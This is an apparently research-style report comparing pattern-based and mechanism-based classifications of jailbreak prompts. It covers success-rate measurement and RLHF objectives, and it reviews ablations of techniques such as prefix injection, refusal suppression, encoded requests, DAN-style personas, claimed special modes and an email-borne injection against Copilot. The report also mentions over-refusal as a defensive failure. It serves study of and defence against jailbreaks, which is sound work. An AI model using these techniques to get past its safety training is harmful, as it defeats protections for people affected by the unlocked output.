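# Classifying jailbreak prompts by mechanism or by visible pattern

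## What a jailbreak prompt is and what a classification of them should do

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a language model give a response that its developers trained it to withhold. Such prompts spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers have since proposed many ways of sorting them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attacks on applications built around language models, counted 1,488 categories across 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label sets. Some schemes sort prompts by what a reader can see in them, and others by a theory of why they work. Choosing between these approaches first requires some idea of what the prompts act on, and then of what a label is for.

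### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is good at little besides continuing text. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In instruction tuning, developers make the model behave more like an assistant by training it on requests paired with good replies, and often on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model to decline or redirect certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the finished model as trained for three objectives that can conflict: language modelling,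 instruction following and safety.

All three objectives shape the same model weights. Safety training doesn't add a separate component that blocks requests, though companies may also put filters around a model to screen its inputs and outputs. The model generates a refusal like any other response, token by token and usually with some randomness, so it refuses a given request with some probability.

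An experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this matters. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. An evaluator that checks for specific and convincing help found none when each request was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, it found at least one such response for half of the requests, though an informal check by hand put the share nearer 42%. The researchers call the explanation a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes may be rambling that the evaluator wrongly counted as help.

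A jailbreak prompt changes the text of a request to make a model more likely to answer it. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the attacker starts with a request P that the model is trained to avoid answering (their mild example asks which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign) and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can use only the chat window, with no access to the model's weights and no way to edit the developer's standing instructions or earlier messages. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also counts changes to the model's settings as jailbreaks, but those involve no prompt to classify.

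The literature disagrees on how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, for instance when an email contains orders for the assistant that summarises it. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two overlap but neither contains the other, because making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks no safety training, and a jailbreak sent to a bare model has no application to override. The second view seems right for this report because it keeps safety training at the centre of the definition. On that view, evidence about injections applies to jailbreaks only with some caution.

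### Harm, attack and response

A jailbreak test involves a requested harm, an attack used to get it, and a response that someone has to judge. People often confuse these, as when they speak of "weapons jailbreaks", which are named for the harm, alongside "role-play jailbreaks", which are named for the attack.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep them apart by design. For MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, they took 264 plain harmful requests in eleven categories of harm, sent them to eight open-weight models, and then sent the same requests again after applying various attacks. For violent crimes the share of unsafe responses went from 1.56% to 16.67%. For sexual content it fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Any attack can in principle carry any request, so a list of harms cannot double as a list of attacks, but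 the figures suggest that what an attack adds depends a good deal on how firmly the models refused the plain request. (The exact percentages deserve little trust. The automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe.)

A model that answers a harmless request has not been jailbroken, however the prompt presents that request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of attacks and found questionable ones, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests filed under political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

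Responses are hard to judge. Wei and colleagues used three outcomes: the model refuses, it gives an on-topic answer to the original request, or the result is unclear. They did not score the quality of the answer. The MLCommons benchmark scores every response twice, once for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and once for whether it gives usable help, because a response can condemn an act and then explain how to do it. Nine reviewers who scored the same 40 responses agreed more on the final verdict of safe or unsafe (reliability of 0.88) than on the two component scores (0.54 and 0.63).

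### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a violating response when a given attack is applied. The rate depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose a tester rewrites 20 harmful requests with the same attack and sends each one once. Twelve of the responses contain no refusal. Five of those twelve are real attempts to answer the request, and the other seven go off topic. Two of the five contain usable help. The attack success rate is 60% if any response without a refusal counts as a violation, 25% if only real attempts count, and 10% if only usable help counts.

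Now let the tester keep the strictest definition but send every rewritten request ten times, counting a request as a success if any of the ten responses passes. With a chance $p$ of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If every request has a one-in-ten chance of success per try, the expected success rate with ten tries is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, even though the attack and the model haven't changed.

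The MLCommons team found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak in published studies. Depending on the study, an attack succeeds if the model does not refuse, if it makes a substantive attempt, or if it delivers what the request was after. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the definition matters by scoring eight attacks on three small open models with several evaluators. Translating requests into languages with little online text succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases, the highest rate of the eight attacks, but only 2.7% of the time according to an evaluator that looks for specific and convincing help, the lowest rate. Much of the gap came from responses that simply translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. These made up 31 of 50 final responses from one of the models. With 50 requests and no repeat runs, the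 study cannot rank attacks in general, but a gap of 93 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Differences in the number of tries can be just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published claim that one attack beat another by 89% to 31% scored the first on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 requests mentioned above from a small Llama 2 model at a high randomness setting, without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 88% for its best attack on that model, though with a different judge.

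Even when definitions and numbers of tries match, the judge's errors may differ between the systems being compared. In an example from the same paper, two systems each give a violating response half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it errs in different directions, so it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. The same can happen with two classes of attack. For instance, attacks that append gibberish may provoke incoherent output that a judge mistakes for compliance. A ranking of classes by success rate is therefore meaningful only if one judge scored the same requests with the same number of tries. The judge must also err about equally on each class, which few studies check.

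### The vocabulary of classification

Anyone who classifies jailbreak prompts has to choose a unit. It can be a single prompt as sent, a template (the reusable wrapper into which an attacker inserts different requests), or a technique, the general idea that many templates share. Damianakis and Psounis label a smaller unit, the span, which is the shortest stretch of text that does one identifiable job. The choice affects every count. A template that attackers use with 500 different requests is 500 prompts but one template, so a survey of prompts will mostly measure how popular each template is. Damianakis and Psounis left one large competition's entries out of their main count because the near-duplicates among them would have dominated it.

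A principle of division is the criterion used to split a class into smaller ones. A library can shelve books by subject or by size, but if it has one shelf for history and another for large books, a large history book belongs on both. In the MLCommons methodology paper, Maple and colleagues require a single criterion at each split and complain that existing taxonomies often mix several, so the same prompt fits more than one branch.

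A classification can give each prompt one label or several. The MLCommons scheme gives every prompt exactly one class, so the shares add up to 100% and each class has its own success rate, but for now it has to exclude prompts that combine several techniques with none clearly dominant. Damianakis and Psounis allow as many labels as apply. Among 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, the median template carried two of their six classes and three of their finer techniques, and only 38.3% belonged to a single class. Most of the 4,663 templates are injections, but jailbreak prompts are probably not much more likely to fit a single class. Multiple labels describe mixed attacks more faithfully but make it harder to tell which technique made an attack succeed.

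Finally, classes can be defined in advance or derived from data. Deriving them from data means collecting prompts, grouping similar ones, and naming the groups. These groups will fit the collection but may not fit other prompts. Damianakis and Psounis instead started with a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, divided into six decisions, and defined a class for each decision that an attacker could interfere with. A class defined this way can cover attacks that nobody has written yet, but it can also be wrong if the account is wrong. The distinction is one of degree, since they also had documented attacks in mind when they chose the six decisions.

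### Four tests

A classification can meet every formal requirement and still be useless, so comparing classifications requires testing what people can do with the labels.

Two people working separately should be able to put the same label on the same prompt. Otherwise, every figure for a class depends on who did the labelling. Agreement tends to fall as classes get finer. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label their templates and compared the results with the first author's labels on 300 of them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. Both scores are high, but the first author had helped to design the scheme, and two outsiders given the same instructions might agree less often.

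A classification should have a place for every attack, and a leftover category is the usual sign that it doesn't. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study of attacks from a red-teaming challenge (an exercise in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses), has seven families of jailbreak and two further labels, one for participants who just asked directly and one for strings that an algorithm had optimised beforehand. A scheme can also achieve full coverage just by having a default class. In the scheme of Damianakis and Psounis, any injection that fits none of the other five classes goes by rule into the class for plain manipulation of the instruction. Because this rule guarantees that everything fits, a better test is how many attacks end up in the default class and how similar they are.

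A label should also help predict attacks not yet seen. Someone who has watched ten attacks of a class succeed against a model should be able to predict something about the eleventh that they could not have predicted without the label. A stronger scheme would let researchers work out in advance what kinds of attack ought to exist. Testing prediction is harder than testing agreement and coverage, which can both be checked on a fixed set of old prompts.

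A defender should be able to tell from the label what to change. Damianakis and Psounis list a type of countermeasure beside each of their classes, and add a new class only if a distinct defence targets it. This rule is sensible, but a listed defence is only a proposal until someone shows that it works on that class and not on others. The defence must also let harmless requests through. The MLCommons team point out that developers can raise a model's score by training it to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is innocent. A label is of little use if it only helps a defender produce this kind of over-refusal.

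### Two kinds of scheme

A pattern scheme defines its classes by features visible in the prompt, such as role-play, a disguised task or a claim to special authority. A reader needs only the text to apply it, but the label doesn't explain why the prompt worked.

A mechanism scheme classifies prompts by why they get past safety training. Wei and colleagues proposed two classes: competing objectives, in which the prompt sets the model's other training goals against its safety goal, and mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. To apply either label, one has to read the prompt and also make a claim about the model, and that claim may be false.

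## Sorting by what the prompt looks like

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 jailbreak prompts into three types, which they called pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. The prompts are all templates and came from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them.

Three of the researchers independently assigned the prompts to eight patterns from an online guide to prompting. They then met to compare results, merged some patterns, added others and relabelled all the prompts, ending with ten patterns and labels that all three accepted. They don't report how often they disagreed before the discussion, so readers can't tell how closely two outsiders using the same scheme would agree.

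### Three types and ten patterns

A pretending prompt changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the request. For example, the question might become a line in a game, but the model is still supposed to answer it. Attention shifting changes both the setting and the apparent task. The user asks the model to continue a story or work out what a program would print, and doing this is meant to produce the forbidden answer. In privilege escalation, the user claims that a special mode or authority lifts the restrictions.

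The table describes the ten patterns in general terms. The number of prompts in each pattern is the number of attempts on a model that Liu and colleagues report, divided by 200, because each prompt accounts for 200 attempts.

| Type | Pattern | What the prompt does | Prompts (of 78) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role play | Gives the model a persona | 70 | 87.4% |
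| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | Has the model take on a responsibility | 62 | 88.1% |
| Pretending | Research experiment | Presents the exchange as an experiment | 2 | 92.8% |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | Asks the model to carry on a text | 3 | 79.8% |
| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | Sets a reasoning task | 2 | 71.8% |
| Attention shifting | Program execution | Asks what a program would produce | 2 | 69.0% |
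| Attention shifting | Translation | Sets a translation task | 1 | 89.5% |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | Invokes a more powerful model | 10 | 93.3% |
| Privilege escalation | Sudo mode | Claims administrator-style access | 2 | 85.0% |
| Privilege escalation | Simulate jailbreaking | Has the model act out being jailbroken | 2 | 93.5% |

Some of the original descriptions have too little detail to apply with confidence. For example, the description of assumed responsibility, the second most common pattern, states only that these prompts get ChatGPT to "assume responsibility" and that this leads to exploitable outputs.

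### How much the labels tell apart

Liu and colleagues report that 97.44% of the prompts use pretending, 17.96% use privilege escalation and 6.41% use attention shifting. That makes 76, 14 and 5 prompts, or 95 labels on 78 prompts. They also report that 77.6% use only pretending. No whole number of prompts out of 78 gives that percentage, but 59 out of 76 does. That reading is consistent with the other counts if 59 prompts use only pretending, 13 combine it with privilege escalation, 4 combine it with attention shifting, and 2 don't use it. The finer patterns overlap more, and their counts in the table sum to 156, an average of two per prompt.

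A class that contains nearly everything doesn't tell a reader much. Information theory has a measure for this. If a share $p$ of the prompts has some label, the uncertainty about whether a randomly drawn prompt has it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the prompts have the label, and falls to 0 when all or none do. For pretending, $p = 76/78$ and $H \approx 0.17$ bits. Someone who guessed "it pretends" every time would be right about 97% of the time without reading a single prompt.

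A label cannot remove more uncertainty about another fact, such as whether the prompt will work, than there was about the label itself. So within this collection, knowing whether a prompt uses pretending can supply at most 0.17 bits about anything else. The limit is 0.68 bits for privilege escalation and 0.34 for attention shifting. The three labels together carry about 1.12 bits, compared with 2.81 if all seven combinations were equally common. Assumed responsibility has the highest limit of any single label in the scheme, at 0.73 bits, but it is also one of the hardest to define precisely.

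These numbers depend on the collection as much as on the scheme. Nearly all the prompts that people were sharing on Jailbreak Chat in early 2023 involved pretending, so the label did little to distinguish them. It would be more useful in a set that also included encoded requests and machine-generated gibberish.

### What the 2023 tests found

To see which prompts worked, Liu and colleagues wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put all 40 questions into all 78 templates and sent each combination five times to GPT-3.5-Turbo and five times to GPT-4, for 31,200 queries in all. They judged the responses by hand. The success rate was 87.2% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.6% on GPT-4. (One passage in their paper gives 87.20% as the figure for GPT-4, but the counts in its tables assign it to the older model.)

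Two of the eight uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, inflate these averages. Both models answered every such question inside a jailbreak template, and GPT-4 also answered every one without a template. Without those two uses, GPT-4 answered 8 of 150 plain requests (5.3%) but 66.1% of the requests inside a jailbreak template. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are only of historical interest.

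The differences between patterns are much harder to interpret. The success rates in the table appear to come from GPT-3.5-Turbo alone, because character role play has 1,539 successes for questions about illegal activities, more than all 78 prompts combined had with GPT-4. In the table, the 14 privilege-escalation prompts succeeded 92.1% of the time, somewhat above the model's overall rate of 87.2%. Liu and colleagues think that combining such prompts with pretending makes them more complex and therefore stronger. They may be right, but 13 of the 14 also use pretending, so it is almost impossible to tell from the data what the claim to authority contributed by itself.

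The results for simulate jailbreaking, the most successful pattern, and program execution, the least successful, are each based on two prompts. In program execution, the model sometimes explained the program instead of answering the question inside it. Versions of the same prompt could also differ more than patterns did. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known family of prompts that give ChatGPT an unrestricted alter ego. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200, a gap of over 50 percentage points, while the best and worst patterns are less than 25 points apart. The researchers attribute the gap between versions to OpenAI having begun to block the older ones, which would mean that success depended partly on how recently someone had reworded the prompt.

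### Where intention comes in

This scheme is only partly visual. Liu and colleagues found the ten patterns by reading prompts, but they grouped the patterns into types by the intention behind them. Their definitions also include claims about what the model is aware of. They write that in pretending, the model is aware that it is answering a question within a game, while in attention shifting it may be unaware that it is revealing anything. A reader can see that a prompt asks for a story, but cannot see whether the story made the model lose track of what it was revealing.

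The definition works only if "intention" means the task that the prompt appears to set. Every jailbreak prompt has the same ultimate purpose, to get an answer to the forbidden request, so if "intention" meant that purpose, no prompt would ever change it. *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has this problem when it restates the three types. It describes pretending as changing the prompt while keeping the main goal, and attention shifting as changing the prompt while leaving the goal unchanged. Readers couldn't tell the two classes apart from these definitions.

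One could repair the scheme by defining all three types by the prompt's text. Readers would check whether the prompt sets a fictional scene, whether it asks for something other than an answer, and whether it claims that a restriction has been lifted. The labels would still overlap, but two readers could check each other's labels.

### Other collections, other classes

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gathered 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, Reddit, Discord and similar places, leaving out those that forum users had voted down. They too read the prompts and derived classes from them, but gave each prompt a single category:

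- Disguised intent (10 prompts) presents the request as research or a joke.
- Role play (141) sets up a persona or an imagined scenario.
- Structured response (42) dictates the form of the answer, for instance as a translation, a continuation or a program.
- Virtual AI simulation (218) asks the model to imitate another AI system, or a version of itself with more privileges or opposite behaviour.
- Hybrid strategies (37) combine several of these.

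Two people applying the final scheme reached an agreement of 0.873, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The categories also divide the material more evenly than the three types of Liu and colleagues, with an entropy of about 1.77 bits out of a possible 2.32. Much of the improvement comes from separating imitation of an AI system from other role play.

Even so, a prompt's category poorly predicted whether it would work. Yu and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and had people judge the responses, counting anything short of a refusal as a success. Average success rates ran from 20% for structured response to 29% for hybrids, with a standard deviation of around 40 points within each category. By a rough calculation from these figures, category accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The subject of the request made more difference. Success rates ranged across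 categories from 4% to 16% for explicit content and from 31% to 40% for misinformation.

A computer can also do the grouping. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts, from 14 online sources between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn each jailbreak prompt into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to group them into 131 "communities". About 90% of these had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers then read the eleven largest and named them Basic, Advanced, Start Prompt, Guidelines, Toxic, Opposite, Virtualization, Exception, Anarchy, Narrative and Fictional.

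These communities are families of near-copies. Prompts that share a long stretch of boilerplate will probably be grouped together whatever else they do, while the same idea expressed in different words can end up in different communities. The community names are also based on different kinds of features. Toxic prompts require profanity in the response, Narrative prompts require a storytelling style, and Opposite prompts set up two characters who contradict each other. Tactics appear within the communities. The Advanced community, for instance, combines claims of a special mode with instructions to disregard earlier text, a false premise about the model's knowledge, and a requirement that it always answer.

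*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) sorts prompts by specific tactic from the start. Its researchers searched two public logs of chatbot conversations for prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through all 16,854 prompts, marking known tactics and proposing new ones. It marked 105,438 instances, or 6.26 per prompt, and the researchers merged those with similar definitions, leaving 5,688 distinct tactics. The tactics they considered new included putting a content warning before the harmful material and wrapping it in humour.

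Over-labelling may account for some of the 6.26 tactics per prompt. The same procedure found about two per prompt in samples from three public safety-training datasets, which *WildTeaming at Scale* criticises for containing too little adversarial material. Still, people who write jailbreak prompts evidently combine several tactics, and a scheme with one label per prompt will hide most of them.

The number of classes is 3, 5, 10, 131 or 5,688, depending on the method, and the two largest counts would change with the similarity threshold. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the study of 1,405 prompts, later drew up another taxonomy, this time from 17 published attacks. This doesn't make the classes arbitrary, but whether a statement such as "most jailbreaks use role-play" is true depends on which prompts were collected and how coarse the scheme is.

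Prompts in different classes can also have similar contents. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled each sentence in Liu and colleagues' prompts. In three patterns (character role play, assumed responsibility and superior model), the most common kind of sentence describes the character the model is to play, usually as someone free of ethical limits. The first two patterns are classed as pretending and the third as privilege escalation.

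### Two meanings of privilege escalation

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining unauthorized rights on a system. Liu and colleagues borrowed the term for prompts that claim a special mode or authority. Such a claim is only text and gives the attacker no new access. It works when the model responds as if its restrictions were gone.

Later work also uses the phrase for something quite different. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that it covers both what he calls alignment bypass, getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and capability abuse, steering an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) into misusing permissions it already has. His main example of capability abuse is EchoLeak, an attack in which a planted email led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to leak data it could already read. The attack didn't need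 to get past a trained refusal, so it wasn't a jailbreak in Wei and colleagues' sense, and it didn't escalate the assistant's privileges either.

The boundaries of the first meaning are also unclear. McHugh counts personas and role-play as alignment bypass, although Liu and colleagues would call them pretending. Rababah and colleagues list DAN under privilege escalation, whereas Shen and colleagues describe the original DAN prompt as simply turning ChatGPT into another character. A count of "privilege escalation attacks" pooled from these sources would mix prompts that claim a special mode, prompts that use fictional characters and attacks that steal email. It is safer to reserve "privilege escalation" for prompts that claim a special mode or authority, and to use McHugh's "capability abuse" for the misuse of an agent's permissions.

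### The case for pattern schemes

Despite these faults, pattern schemes can do things that a theory of safety training cannot easily do. The labels depend only on the prompt's text, so Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues could sort prompts aimed at commercial models whose weights and training they could not inspect. A pattern label also stays correct when the model changes. A DAN prompt from January 2023 is still role-play even if every current model refuses it, whereas an explanation of why it works may hold for one model but not the next.

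Sorting by visible pattern also lets researchers track how prompts spread. Shen and colleagues first found a prompt from the Basic community on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord, and after October the family stopped spreading. Websites that collect prompts lagged behind Reddit and Discord by 23 days on average. Finding out which prompts are in circulation requires classes of this sort, because a mechanism class such as competing objectives would group many unrelated families together.

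These families exist largely because people copy prompts. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people, half of them self-described experts, to get a believable fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Of the 46 experts, 41 imitated existing prompts, often including the characters' names. The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%. Most novices began by asking directly, which failed. Some then came up with disguised intent and role-play on their own, so these patterns don't spread by imitation alone. The study used one task and one model, so it isn't evidence of how people approach other requests.

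Pattern labels often pick out a genre of writing that includes harmless prompts as well as attacks, which is a bigger problem for spotting attacks than for describing them. When Shen and colleagues mapped their whole collection by meaning, most jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, because harmless users also ask chatbots to play characters.

Lists built from existing prompts also leave gaps. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues used a kind of disguised intent that the researchers had not seen in their 448 prompts: claiming that an answer would protect someone. Every participant who tried it got at least one detailed response. Liu and colleagues had already noted that their scheme rests solely on existing prompts, that other ways past the restrictions probably exist, and that capturing most of them would require a top-down taxonomy.

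## Sorting by how safety training fails

Wei and colleagues built the kind of top-down scheme that Liu and colleagues had said would be needed. They looked at how developers train chat models, proposed two ways that training could fail (competing objectives and mismatched generalization), and wrote attacks to test them. They concluded that jailbreaks follow from current training methods and aren't just isolated bugs.

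### Competing objectives

The argument for competing objectives starts from the three objectives of training (language modelling, instruction following and safety) and has three steps:

1. These objectives can favour different responses to the same prompt.
2. An attacker can write a prompt for which any refusal does badly on language modelling or instruction following.
3. Nothing in the training guarantees that safety wins in such a case, so the model will sometimes answer.

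Wei and colleagues illustrate this with two simple attacks. In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its response with a phrase that refusals rarely follow. The model tends to comply because asking for an opening phrase is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. After that phrase, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation based on the pretraining text. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Instruction following matters more here, because a model that follows the rules is less likely to start a refusal.

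As evidence that the objectives can conflict, the researchers point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) sets out the method. OpenAI first trained a model on replies written by people (the supervised model). It then had people rank responses and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, it adjusted the supervised model to maximise

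$$E_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim\mathrm{pretraining}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, $\pi$, diverges from the supervised model, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The $\gamma$ term rewards $\pi$ for still predicting pretraining text well.

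Safety has no separate term, so anything this stage teaches about refusing comes through the reward $r$. Because $r$ also has to cover helpfulness, one conflict is between safety and helpfulness within the reward itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its criteria could clash when a user asked for something harmful, and it put helpfulness first during training.

A second conflict can arise between the reward and the divergence penalty. Wei and colleagues describe this as a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as pretraining left it, but the formula uses the supervised model. If the supervised model already refuses a request, the penalty therefore favours refusing too. A third conflict can arise between the reward and the pretraining term, though the method doesn't require that term, and OpenAI also trained a version with $\gamma$ set to zero. Even with the term included,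 a model could in principle satisfy both by refusing in chats and continuing text elsewhere, so an attacker needs a prompt that combines a chat request with text to continue.

With $\gamma$ at zero, one can work out the best possible $\pi$ exactly. Suppose for simplicity that the model has only two possible responses to a harmful request, answering and refusing, and let $\Delta$ be the extra reward for refusing. Then

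$$\text{odds of answering}=\text{odds under the supervised model}\times e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and $\Delta$ is large enough to divide the odds of answering by 99. The final model then answers 1% of the time. If an opening phrase raises the supervised model's odds of answering to 99 to 1 and $\Delta$ stays the same, the final model answers half the time, even though the reward model still scores a refusal higher by the same margin. Real training won't reach this optimum for every prompt, especially for prompts it didn't include. But the calculation shows how a conflict can lead the final model to answer even when the reward model has made no mistake.

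### Mismatched generalization

The second hypothesis is that safety training does not cover everything a model learns to do in pretraining, which uses more text and more varied text. A model can learn from pretraining to read rare languages, computer encodings and odd formats, and to follow instructions written in them. If safety training includes few or no examples in these forms, the model may understand a harmful request written in one of them and answer it because it has not learned to refuse it.

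InstructGPT started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on a broad range of internet text. The later stages used far less data: about 13,000 prompts for the written replies, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the final adjustment. More than 96% of this data was in English, and harmful requests made up at most part of it.

In the odds formula, mismatched generalization makes $\Delta$ too small. If the reward model doesn't classify an encoded request as harmful, $\Delta$ might fall to zero, and the final model in the example would again answer half the time. The opening phrase produced the same result by outweighing the preference for refusing, but here that preference is missing.

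The weakest part of the argument is the claim that instruction following generalises to more kinds of input than refusal does. Wei and colleagues could not see OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety training data, and say only that it probably lacked encoded requests. Instruction tuning probably contained few encoded requests too, yet GPT-4 could follow them, so a lack of examples can't fully explain why refusal fails on them. Perhaps answering generalises more easily because pretraining text contains many more questions followed by answers than by refusals, but this guess would need its own test.

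Later work has sometimes changed the hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) defines mismatched generalization as unsafe content that appears in the pretraining data but not in the safety data, which is a gap in topics. This definition would miss Wei and colleagues' main example, which is a familiar topic in an unfamiliar form.

### The 2023 experiment

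In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a control that sent the request unchanged, and four were popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The researchers based most of the rest on their two hypotheses, sometimes combining several ideas in one prompt.

They used two sets of requests. The smaller had 32, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. It was meant to be a hard test, because both companies had used examples like these to improve their models' safety. The larger set had 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The researchers didn't look at this set until they had finished collecting data, and they tested only the three most successful attacks on it. They turned off random sampling, took one response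 to each prompt and labelled the roughly 5,500 responses by hand.

The best combination succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on 93% of the larger set. With Claude v1.3, the best succeeded on 27 of the 32 and on 89% of the larger set. On all three models, at least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests, though each request had 28 tries.

These results show that attacks inspired by the two hypotheses worked, but not that they worked for the reasons given. An attack that combines five ideas might succeed because of any one of them. Better evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of an attack and kept the rest the same.

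### What the ablations show

The table gives the number of successes out of 32 requests, converted from the published rates.

| What the prompt does | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the plain request | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks for an opening phrase that makes refusal unlikely | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Asks for a plain greeting instead | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sets rules that exclude the usual refusals | 8 | 9 | 5 |
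| Reverses those rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encodes the request and asks for an encoded answer | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Encodes only the request | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks only for an encoded answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Changing the opening phrase cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 0.22 to 0.06, or from 7 of 32 requests to 2. Wei and colleagues take this as support for competing objectives, but a difference of five requests is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally effective, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.15 by Fisher's exact test, which treats the samples as independent. They aren't independent, because both versions used the same 32 requests. A paired test would give between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how many requests succeeded with both. The result on GPT-3.5 Turbo is more convincing, because successes fell from 9 to 1 and Fisher's test gives about 0.01. Neither version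 ever worked on Claude v1.3, so the ablation provides no evidence there.

Reversing the rules had a clearer effect. On GPT-4 the success rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00, or from 8 requests to none, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 200. The rate also fell on the other two models. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the reversed rules encourage the model to refuse as well as removing the pressure against refusing. But on GPT-4 the original rules also succeeded on 8 requests when the plain request succeeded on only 1, and the probability of a gap that large by chance is about 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence that the rules matter.

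The encoding results complicate the other hypothesis, mismatched generalization. Encoding both the request and the answer succeeded 11 times on GPT-4 and 12 times on Claude. Encoding only the request succeeded 3 times on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while encoding only the answer succeeded twice on GPT-4 and once on Claude. These counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that encoding both works better because the words a model has already written affect whether it refuses, and encoding the output changes those words, much as an opening phrase does. Their main example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to succeed in good part for reasons other than unfamiliar input.

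### A model that couldn't read the request

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an on-topic harmful answer to only one of the 32 encoded requests. It refused two, and the other 29 responses were unclear, mostly because the model could not understand the text. It also failed a harmless question in the same encoding. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it answered 11 of the requests and refused the other 21.

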